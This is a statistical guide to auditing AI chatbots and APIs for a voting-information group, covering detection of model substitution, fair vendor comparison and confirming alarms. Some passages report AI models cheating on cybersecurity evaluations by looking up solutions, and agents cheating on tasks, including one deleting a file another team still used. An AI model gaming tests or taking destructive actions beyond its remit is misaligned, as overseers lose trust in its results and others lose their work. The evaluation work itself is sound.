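The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included models that have to reason before they answer, which makes each request more expensive. The search left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so these figures may not hold for the most expensive models.

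A separate trial monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. After a change like that, the auditor has to search for border inputs again, because a border input for one model is rarely a border input for another.

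### Checking resold access

Resellers can profit from substituting models by charging for an expensive one and running a cheap one. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services with a fingerprinting tool that matches answers to known models, and 11 endpoints (45.8%) matched the wrong model. In trials with known models, the tool wrongly rejected only 3% of endpoints that served the model they claimed to, so false rejections can't explain most of these failures.

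Individual fingerprint matches are less certain. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics contest. A model that small would probably have done much worse. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test, in which the auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of, for example, letters, numbers or colors. Models favor certain options even when they are supposed to choose at random. One might pick 7 in 40% of its answers, and another in 10%. The auditor asks the reseller's endpoint five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source,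 usually the model's official service. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question. The formula that combines the five p-values lets one very small value dominate, so a substitution that shows up in only one question can still trigger an alarm.

The researchers paired 16 models in all 240 combinations of claimed and actual model, and the test clearly separated endpoints that served the claimed model from those that served a substitute. For the four claimed models they analyzed in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the stored answers added a one-time cost of up to $0.96 per model.

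### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider can save money with less risk of detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If the substituted share is s, the auditor sees a mixture:

observed answers = (1 − s) × claimed model's answers + s × substitute's answers

If only a share s of requests goes to the substitute model, the difference between the observed and expected frequencies shrinks in proportion to s. In general, a test that compares frequencies then needs 1/s² times as many answers as it would under full substitution. In the example with the number 7, full substitution lowers its frequency from 40% to 10%, and the auditor needs about 21 answers to detect this with 80% power. If only a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the frequency falls to 37%, and the auditor needs about 2,100.

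Substitution is easier to detect when the substitute gives telltale answers, which the claimed model would almost never give. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are telltale and none of the claimed model's are. If the substitute handles every request, five requests give at least a 95% chance of seeing a telltale answer. If it handles 10% of requests, the same chance takes 59 requests, and if it handles 1%, 598. The number needed grows only in proportion to 1/s, where s is the share of requests the substitute handles.

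In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) use this pattern to decide how many requests to send to the suspect endpoint before they contact it. They ask known models for random numbers or strings and measure how often each gives an answer untypical of the claimed model. When a substitute model answered 30% of requests, their test had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but only for pairs of models that the preliminary measurements had shown to be distinguishable.

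Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also look for untypical answers, but they use ordinary prompts and a trusted copy of an open model. The copy calculates how surprising each answer is. Honest providers use different temperatures, which make a whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the test first fits one temperature to the batch. It then counts the answers that are still at least three standard deviations too surprising. These are the chances of detecting substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, using default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens:

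| Substitute | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last two rows involve the same previous release, so the way a host runs a substitute can decide whether the test notices it.

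An auditor may also want to estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute model. In simulations by Miao and colleagues where half of the requests went to a substitute, the estimate was typically off by 6 percentage points with 250 requests and by 3 with 1,000. The substitute had to be one of the models whose answers the auditor had stored.

All these figures assume that the provider routes each request independently. Anthropic's 2025 routing error tended to keep affecting the same users, so an auditor with one account might have seen no misrouted answers or almost only misrouted ones. A dishonest provider could also recognize a test that asks for a random number and send it to the genuine model.

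### Harmless changes that raise alarms

In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct because the distribution of answers had changed, but users may not have noticed any difference. The test alone could not have distinguished this hardware change from Together AI's switch to another model.

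A change in settings can also make an endpoint fail an audit when the model hasn't changed. Miao and colleagues altered the settings of endpoints that still ran the claimed model. Instructions such as answering in lower case or in a particular data format made DeepSeek's model fail at least 99% of audits. With smaller changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69%. The researchers also acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from the claimed model with search or tools added.

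An auditor can set the threshold so that the test tolerates known harmless variation. Mei and colleagues calibrated their test on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and it flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. When they left settings that discourage repeated words out of the calibration, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. But tolerating more variation makes a test less able to detect real substitutions. With the same calibration and 200 requests, their adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank test never detected a 10% substitution in short answers.

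According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a classifier trained to recognize models mostly ignores a new temperature or system prompt, while a score based on exact probabilities tests the precise configuration. The classifier would be better for a voting audit, where detecting a new model matters more than detecting new hardware. A researcher who has to reproduce an experiment exactly may want the score based on exact probabilities.

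### What this means for chat products

Most of these methods don't work on the websites and apps that voters use. Chat products generally don't provide log-probabilities or let users set the temperature, and the auditor has no trusted copy of a closed model. B3IT also doesn't work on every API, because it needs a low temperature and a visible first token. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

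The voting group could run an hourly identity test on each company's API instead, but that would miss changes to the product around the model, such as the three behind the Claude Code complaints of 2026. The prompt "x" is also unlikely to trigger a web search or a filter on election questions. The group should therefore still run its weekly panel on the chat product when the identity test finds no change.

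Model equality testing and the multiple-choice test need only text, so the group could adapt them to a website by using the chatbot's own earlier answers as the reference. Either test would take about 250 requests, or five hours at the pace Wang and colleagues used for chat websites. But collecting the 5,000 stored answers in Miao and colleagues' design would take 100 hours per chatbot. The group would have to use a smaller reference, which reduces statistical power, and measure the false-alarm rate on weeks without a known change before relying on the result.

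## Comparing vendors fairly

So far the voting group has compared each chatbot with its own past or with a fixed limit. The group's readers will also want to know which of the four chatbots is most reliable. Suppose that in one week vendor A's chatbot fails on 10% of answers and vendor B's on 15%. (These figures, like the group's others, are invented.) The gap may be real, or it may come from chance or from how the group ran the test.

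### Default products or best settings

A fair comparison keeps everything equal except the vendor, but what "equal" means depends on the question. Comparing default products shows which chatbot gives an ordinary voter the fewest false answers, while comparing best settings shows which gives the fewest after someone has set it up well. An election office choosing a chatbot for its help desk needs the comparison of best settings.

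| Condition | Default products | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and dates | Same for every vendor | Same for every vendor |
| User | Someone without an account, or with a new one if the vendor requires it | A trained member of staff |
| Subscription tier | Free | The best tier below one price limit |
| Search | Whatever the product does on its own | On for every vendor |
| Extra instructions | None | The vendor's own advice, or equal effort for each |
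| Scoring | Same rule, judge and answer key | Same rule, judge and answer key |

Some chatbots search the web more readily than others. When comparing default products, the group should not correct for that difference, because voters encounter it too. Testing one vendor's free product against another's paid one answers neither question.

The group should use practice questions, separate from the 200 panel questions, to choose the best settings. If it instead tried ten equally good settings of one chatbot on the panel questions and kept the one with the lowest failure rate, chance alone would make that setting look about 1.5 percentage points better than it is. This would favor vendors that offer more settings.

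The group also has to name the product it tested, since one company may sell several. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Asking all four chatbots at the same time

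Suppose the group tests vendor A on Monday and Tuesday and vendor B on Thursday and Friday. On Wednesday, a court ruling changes the correct answers to 20 of the 200 questions. Every chatbot used to get all 20 right and now fails half of them. The ruling adds 5 percentage points to B's failure rate, as much as the whole gap between the vendors, and nothing to A's.

To prevent this, the group can divide its week of testing into 400 short blocks. In each block, it puts one question to all four chatbots within about ten minutes, in an order a computer picks at random. Each question appears in two blocks on different days. The ruling then affects all four vendors about equally. Because the order is random, problems that build up during a block, such as a slowing connection, don't always affect the same vendor.

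If vendor B has an outage, the group should repeat the whole block later with all four chatbots. If it repeated only B's question, B's answer would come from a different day than the others. The group should also report the outage as a separate figure in the results.

### A paired example

With 200 prompts each asked twice and an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 1.9 points for vendor A's failure rate and 2.3 for vendor B's. The paired formula for one chatbot on two dates also works for the gap between two vendors, using the correlation between the vendors' averages for each prompt, which is 0.5 in this example.

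| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.9 points | −0.8 to 10.8 | 0.09 |
| Paired | 2.1 points | 0.9 to 9.1 | 0.02 |

Many published comparisons give only a total score for each model, so readers can't compare the models question by question. Wang offers a rule of thumb for such cases, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The voting group's paired standard error of 2.1 points fits this rule, since the vendors' individual standard errors are 1.9 and 2.3 points.

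Collecting four answers to each question instead of two would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points, and a 5-point gap would then have a p-value of about 0.006.

### Six comparisons instead of one

Four vendors make six pairs. If all four chatbots were equally good, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one pair differed significantly at the 5% level. Holm's correction reduces this to at most 5%. The group sorts the six p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that pair and all later ones count as not significant.

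Suppose vendor C fails 12% of the time and vendor D 13%, with the same correlation of 0.5 between every two vendors:

| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 points | 0.017 | 0.0083 |
| A and D | 3 points | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| B and C | 3 points | 0.17 | 0.0125 |
| A and C | 2 points | 0.31 | 0.017 |
| B and D | 2 points | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| C and D | 1 point | 0.63 | 0.05 |

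The smallest p-value is already above its limit, so the group can't report any difference between the vendors. If it had named A and B as its main comparison in a dated plan before collecting the answers, it could have tested that pair alone at the 5% level, and the gap would have been statistically significant. It can't choose the pair after seeing the results, because chance is most likely to have enlarged the largest of the six gaps.

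A larger panel would also solve the problem. The group would need about 430 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap at the limit of 0.0083.

### Refusals can reverse a ranking

Suppose one chatbot often refuses to answer questions about voting and another almost never does. Here are their results on 400 questions:

| | Cautious chatbot | Talkative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 32 | 40 |
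| Refusals | 120 | 8 |
| Correct answers | 248 | 352 |
| Failure rate if refusals are failures | 38% | 12% |
| Failure rate if refusals are successes | 8% | 10% |
| Failure rate if refusals are missing | 11.4% | 10.2% |

The cautious chatbot scores higher only if refusals count as successes. The gaps in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance, but a ranking would still put one chatbot above the other.

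Leaving refusals out means the two chatbots are no longer scored on the same questions. If the cautious chatbot refuses mainly the hard ones, its failure rate is based on an easier set.

The group should therefore publish false answers and refusals separately, each as a share of all questions asked. In this example, the cautious chatbot gives false answers to 8% of questions and refuses 30%, while the talkative one gives false answers to 10% and refuses 2%. Readers can then decide how bad a refusal is. If it links to the state's election office, the voter may need only another minute to find the answer, but a voter who is given a false deadline may miss the chance to vote.

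### How certain is first place?

A ranking shows the order of the vendors but not the size of the gaps between them. If all four chatbots truly failed 10% of the time, the voting group would still measure an average gap of about 2.8 points between first and last place. If one chatbot truly failed 10% of the time and another 11%, the worse one would rank higher about three times in ten.

An auditor can show this uncertainty by giving each vendor a range of ranks. A vendor's best possible rank is one more than the number of vendors that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of vendors minus the number that are significantly worse. In the example with six pairs, no difference is significant after Holm's correction, so every vendor's range runs from first to fourth.

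An error bar for each vendor can't replace the pairwise tests. Vendor A's 95% interval runs from 6.3% to 13.7% and vendor B's from 10.6% to 19.4%. These intervals overlap, but the paired test of the gap between A and B alone gives a p-value of 0.02. Wang points out that a single error bar per model can't work for every comparison on a leaderboard, because the measured difference between two similar models may be much less noisy than the difference between either of them and a third.

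A published ranking may contain few statistically significant differences. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published how often five models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, for example by looking up the solution online. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), while Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If every model had 475 independent runs, only one of the ten pairwise differences, between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, would be significant after Holm's correction. With first place meaning the least cheating, GPT-5.4 could then rank anywhere from second to fifth, Mythos Preview from first to fourth, and the other three from first to fifth.

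AISI used a language model to spot the cheating and warns that the model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. If it missed more cases for one vendor than for another, the vendors' ranking could change too. NIST also found cheating in its own past evaluations, but it does not treat the figures as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model" because the benchmarks covered different models and numbers of samples.

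### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest comparisons of chatbots on news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One broadcaster asked them in two languages, so there were 23 sets of answers for each assistant. Journalists scored 2,709 answers in all.

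Much of the design was fair. The questions came from what audiences searched for, each one started a new chat, and the journalists didn't know which assistant wrote each answer. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. The study left out refusals, but this hardly matters because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

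The table shows the share of answers with a significant problem. The last three columns are three of the study's criteria:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |

Gemini came last by a margin far too large to be chance, yet it had the fewest significant errors of fact. Its overall result came mostly from sourcing, a criterion that also penalized answers with no direct sources. A reader who wanted to know which assistant gets facts wrong least often would draw the wrong conclusion from the overall ranking. (Gemini's lead over Perplexity on facts is small enough to be chance, and it did worst on the accuracy of direct quotations.)

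The headline figures have no confidence intervals. ChatGPT and Copilot are too close to rank. If all answers were independent, Perplexity's 6-point lead over ChatGPT would have a standard error of 2.5 points and would remain statistically significant after Holm's correction. But the answers cover only 30 questions, and some were much harder than others. For example, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If this clustering by question doubled the variance of the lead, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the lead could be due to chance.

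Each broadcaster asked each assistant each question only once, so the study can't distinguish a lasting weakness in one language from chance variation. Full Fact could measure that variation by asking its questions daily, but it had only 22 of them.

The wording of the prompts is a more serious problem. Each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. Both choices helped the broadcasters see how assistants treat their journalism, but ordinary users don't usually ask this way. The EBU found that the request didn't stop assistants from using other sources. It could still have affected how they cited sources, and sourcing determined which assistant ranked last. Asking some of the questions without the request would have shown whether it changed the citations.

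### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Each of 20 models gets a score, which is its share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These are some of the scores:

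| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is real by any reasonable calculation, but the small gaps may not be. Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as an interval from 140 independent runs. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% lies just outside it, but that doesn't prove Neon cheats more, because Neon's score is uncertain too. If its standard error were the same as that of Opus 5.5, about 1.7 points, the unpaired p-value for the gap would be 0.10. Comparing all 20 models involves 190 pairs, so Holm's correction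 would require even the clearest difference to have a p-value below 0.0003.

Repeating each variant is good practice, but the number of scenarios limits the precision. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Swapping out that scenario would bring the score to zero. Scenarios in the same environment may also produce similar behavior, which would make the 25 less informative than 25 independent scenarios.

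The scores also vary widely within one company. Google's models scored from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 did worse than Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker therefore supports claims about particular models much better than claims about vendors.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios suit one vendor's models. Outsiders can still compare models within each environment, because Gray Swan publishes those results. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

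### Hosts that offer the same open model

Sometimes the vendors all sell the same model. Anyone can download an open model, but running a large one is expensive. The official guide for one of these, Kimi K2, calls for at least 16 specialized processors to handle long inputs. Many users therefore rent access from a vendor, which may run the model at lower precision, use different software, or substitute another model.

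Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compare hosts by measuring how far each one departs from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. The auditor sends the same short prompts to every host many times and sorts the replies into categories fixed in advance. With qᵢ for the share of a host's replies in category i and pᵢ for the trusted copy's probability of that category, the distance for one prompt is

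distance = Σᵢ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

If the trusted copy's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, and a host's replies split 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is 0.09. Even a faithful host will have a distance above zero by chance, so the method simulates 20,000 samples from the trusted copy and subtracts their average distance. It also smooths the observed shares slightly. The host's average fidelity loss is the remaining distance averaged over all prompts. Holm's correction then adjusts for the number of hosts.

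An average can hide a host that usually runs the right model but sometimes switches to an altered one, so the researchers also had each host write 20 separate texts. They used the trusted copy to calculate how unlikely each text was, compared with how unlikely the copy's own writing typically is. The host's extreme fidelity loss is based on the most extreme of these 20 results.

Across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models, neither measure had much detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test. But on Terminal-Bench, which sets long command-line tasks, versions with large extreme losses had lower pass rates on tasks that used more of the host's output, perhaps because those tasks have more chances to encounter an altered version of the model. Seven versions are too few to show that the extreme losses caused the failures.

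A host with a high score differs from the trusted copy, but it isn't necessarily worse or dishonest. Most average scores come from a single period of testing, so they may reflect a temporary problem. A fair ranking would require testing every host in each of several periods. The p-values are also somewhat too small, because they are calculated as if the trusted copy's probabilities were exact.

### Answering vendors' objections

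Vendors often object that an audit tested an old version. When the EBU collected its answers, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default, but by October 16, 2025, shortly before the results came out, it used GPT-5. OpenAI could therefore say that the results no longer described its product. Google couldn't say the same about Gemini, because its free default was 2.5 Flash on both dates. The voting group can meet this objection by stating the test dates in its headline finding and rerunning the panel on the new version before it publishes. The rerun costs $200 per chatbot. If the group reruns the panel for one vendor, it should do so for all four in the same blocks, so that the comparison doesn't mix dates.

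Vendors may also call the prompts unrepresentative. The EBU can answer that its questions came from real searches and that it didn't select them for difficulty. NPR and NewsGuard deliberately built their 30 questions on false stories. In one example from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Such questions are good for measuring resistance to propaganda, but they don't show how often chatbots fail on ordinary news questions. The voting group can publish each vendor's failure rate for registration, identification and polling places, and invite the vendors to weight the topics themselves. If vendor A has a lower failure rate than vendor B on all three topics, it will rank higher whatever weights are used.

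A vendor's complaint that the group used the wrong settings is a serious objection to a comparison of best settings, so the group should ask every vendor for its recommended settings before that test begins. The objection is much weaker when the group compares default products, provided that it tested the public product and not an API. If vendor B shows that its failure rate falls from 15% to 10% when users switch on longer reasoning, the group should publish that result next to the original one, so that voters can learn how to get better answers and see that vendor B could improve its default.

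## From an alarm to a published finding

Suppose one of the voting group's chatbots fails on 64 of its 400 answers in one week. (The figures are invented, as before.) That is a failure rate of 16%, up from a long-run 10% and well above the control chart's upper limit of 12.8%, so the chart signals an alarm. Before the group tells anyone that the chatbot got worse, it should rule out more ordinary explanations, starting with those it can check without collecting new answers.

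### Four checks on the answers it already has

| Check | What the group finds | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection errors | A faulty proxy sent six Georgia questions from Ohio | 60 of 394 (15.2%) |
| Changed interface | The saved pages show the same layout and defaults | 60 of 394 |
| Changed judge | Stored baseline answers, rescored the same day, get nearly the same verdicts | 60 of 394 |
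| Changed correct answers | One state moved its registration deadline, which affects eight answers | 53 of 386 (13.7%) |

The six Georgia questions didn't name a state, so four of the answers gave Ohio's rules and failed. The group discards all six, because dropping only the four failures would make the chatbot look better than it is. It also has to check its baseline weeks for the same fault. If it looked for faulty questions only after bad weeks, it would remove failures only from those weeks and could hide a real decline.

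*Best Practice* (2026) recommends reading the transcripts of failed or odd answers, because total scores can hide such faults. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), also warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example at lower numerical precision or with a configuration error.

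An interface change can cause an error in the audit or be a real change in the product. If a new page layout makes the group's software copy only the first paragraph of each answer, the group has to repair the software and extract the answers again. If the company starts giving every visitor shorter answers by default, voters get those answers too, so the group should include them in the failure rate.

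### The deadline that moved

In the week of the alarm, a court moved one state's registration deadline from October 5 to October 13. The group updated its answer key, but in seven of its eight answers to the four questions about that deadline, the chatbot still gave October 5, which had been correct the week before.

The group can find such cases by also scoring the new answers against last week's key. An answer that passes under the old key and fails under the new one is outdated. The seven answers are still failures, because they could make a voter give up a week too early. The group should publish them as a slow response to a change in the law. They aren't evidence that the chatbot changed, so the group leaves all four questions out of the comparison over time.

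If the group had forgotten to update its key, it would have marked the seven outdated answers right and the one correct answer wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in five widely used tests of factual knowledge. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated official answers. One test still listed China as the most populous country. On 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test and the model, the model gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong. The researchers used a program to look up the current answers, and it was right in only about 90% of the cases they checked, so some of their "outdated" labels may be mistaken. A person should therefore confirm every change to the voting group's key with the state's election office.

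Without the four questions, the baseline failure rate is 10.2%. The remaining rise is 3.5 points, still more than three standard deviations, so the alarm stands.

### Why the alarm overstates the change

The group is looking at this week only because its failure rate was unusually high, and chance probably helped to make it so. With a weekly standard deviation of 0.95 points, the chart signals when the measured rise exceeds about 2.85 points. A smaller true rise can set it off only in a week when chance adds to it:

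| True rise | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average measured rise in alarm weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3% | 3.2 points |
| 2 points | 19% | 3.4 points |
| 3 points | 56% | 3.7 points |
| 4 points | 89% | 4.2 points |

If the true rise were only 2 points, the group would therefore typically measure a rise of 3.5. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that this exaggeration grows as power falls. They also prove that when power is below 50% and an auditor looks only at significant results, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the table's first row, the usual interval would miss the true rise in about 97% of alarm weeks.

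The same thing happens in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the clinical trials it covers have a median power of 13%. At that power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9. According to *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), researchers can then use the inflated effect to plan the next trial, recruit too few patients, and conclude that the first result failed to replicate. If the voting group planned its next sample to detect a rise of 3.5 points and the true rise was 2, it would collect only about a third of the answers it needs.

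### The confirmatory sample

The group now needs answers that did not contribute to the alarm. It asks each of the remaining 196 questions eight more times over the next seven days and compares the new answers with eight stored answers to each question from the baseline period. The group fixes the sample size and the test before the first answer arrives. The sample costs $784, takes about 31 hours of querying, and has a minimum detectable change of 1.9 points.

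Suppose the chatbot fails 12.4% of the time in the new sample, compared with 10.2% in the baseline. The rise is 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8 and a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.8. The group should report this estimate without adding data from the alarm week, which would bring back some of the exaggeration.

That interval doesn't allow for shocks that affect a whole week's answers. If such shocks had a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval would widen to between −0.5 and 4.9, and the group would have to spread the sample over several weeks.

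After a false alarm, the test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly confirming a rise. With three attempts the chance would be about 7%, so the group gets one sample per alarm. If the sample doesn't confirm the rise, the group should publish the result as "not confirmed", with its interval. The change may still have been real but brief, like the 16 hours in which Grok ran on obsolete instructions. The stored answers would then be evidence of an incident, but not of a lasting decline.

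### When the change began

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, point out that an alarm doesn't show when a change happened, or even whether one did. Their method tests, for each possible starting date up to the alarm, whether the data fit a change on that date. The dates the test can't reject form a confidence set.

They prove that, for a control chart, no such set of past dates can be guaranteed to contain the true date 95% of the time overall, because the chart will eventually raise a false alarm, and then there is no true date to find. The guarantee covers only alarms that come after a real change, which is one more reason to confirm the change first.

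The set may span several weeks. If the vendor released a new model in one week and a misleading page reached the top of the search results in another, auditors can't use the timing to choose between the two explanations.

### What outsiders can say about the cause

The confirmatory sample supports the claim that the chatbot's behavior changed, but not that the company changed its policy. Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025 because of server bugs, and an outsider who knew only the dates could easily have wrongly attributed the decline to a policy. Metaxa and Engler likewise treat the jumps in refusals that AI Watchman recorded only as possible signs of internal policy decisions.

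An interrupted time series makes better use of the dates. The auditor estimates the level and trend before a known event, projects both forward, and compares the projection with what happened. If a chatbot's failure rate had been rising by 0.1 points a week all year, the ten weeks after any date would average 1 point higher than the ten weeks before. An auditor who simply compared the two averages would wrongly attribute the rise to whatever happened on that date. The date of the event has to come from outside the data, such as from a release note. If the auditor picked the date with the biggest jump, they would exaggerate the effect again.

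The group could narrow down the cause by also asking about a comparison topic, such as passport applications, which involve official rules and deadlines too. New instructions about elections should affect only the voting answers, while a new model would probably affect both. Suppose failures on passport questions rose by 0.2 points, with the same standard error of 0.8. The extra rise on voting questions is then 2.0 points, but its interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2, because the passport estimate adds its own chance error. The group needs passport answers from before the change, so it has to include these questions from the start.

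Comparing vendors helps rule out causes that all the chatbots share. If the other three chatbots' failure rates rose by 0.1 points on average, the extra rise is 2.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.9 if the vendors' errors are independent. Averaging three vendors makes this comparison more precise than the one with passport questions. It still can't show whether the cause was a new model, new instructions or a change in that chatbot's search tool.

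To go further, the group needs other kinds of evidence. An identity test that raises an alarm on the same day would point to a change in the model or how it runs, and a published system prompt could show that the instructions changed. The company's account is often the only direct evidence of why it made a change.

### What to fix in advance

Every decision described so far lets the group choose, perhaps without noticing, the version that makes a better story. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models' estimates are pulled towards a number mentioned beforehand. Vaccaro ran the experiment in 2,430 reasonable ways, varying the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on these choices, the results ranged from a strong pull towards the number to a strong push away from it.

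The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. The voting group's plan could contain these entries:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | False answers as a share of first answers, on the free web version, with the weights for each topic |
| Alarm threshold | A weekly rate more than three standard deviations above the frozen baseline |
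| Exclusions | Every answer affected by a collection fault; every question whose correct answer has changed |
| Judge | Exact version and instructions; baseline answers rescored on the same day |
| Confirmatory sample | All remaining questions, eight answers each, over seven days |
| Test | Paired comparison with the baseline, two-sided, at the 5% level |
| Stopping rule | One sample per alarm, with no early stopping, published whatever it shows |

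Vaccaro accepts plans that proceed in stages, as this one does, if the rules for moving between stages are written down first. The group can still report unexpected findings, but it should label them as exploratory and confirm them in a separate registered study.

Vaccaro rejects the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Low costs make it more necessary, Vaccaro argues, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report one. A more serious problem is that they can do this before they register. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are supposed to disclose their pilot tests, but they could lie. The voting group's plan is harder to abuse this way because it commits the group to analyzing answers that chatbots will give in future weeks.

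The group also has to choose its significance level in advance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends p-values below 0.005 for new causal claims. The group's confirmatory result, with a p-value of 0.006, would narrowly miss that threshold. A stricter level reduces false claims, but Van Zwet and Cator warn that it also makes the results that pass more exaggerated. Publishing every confirmatory sample avoids that problem because readers also see the estimates that don't pass.

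### What to publish afterwards

Official guidance is better developed for benchmark tests than for continuous audits. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. In AI 800-3, published in February, NIST argues that evaluators should disclose the assumptions behind their statistics and define which accuracy they are estimating. In AI 800-4, published in March, NIST (2026) records repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. The international network's document covers automated tests of models but not the interpretation of results.

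The voting group can still take most of its list from these sources. It should publish:

- the prompts, apart from the sealed reserve
- every raw answer, with its time, route, account type and product settings
- the dated answer keys
- the judge's exact version, instructions and measured accuracy, and how the group chose the answers that people labeled, as Arawjo recommends
- all exclusions and departures from the plan, with reasons
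- confidence intervals, and the minimum detectable change for chatbots that raised no alarm
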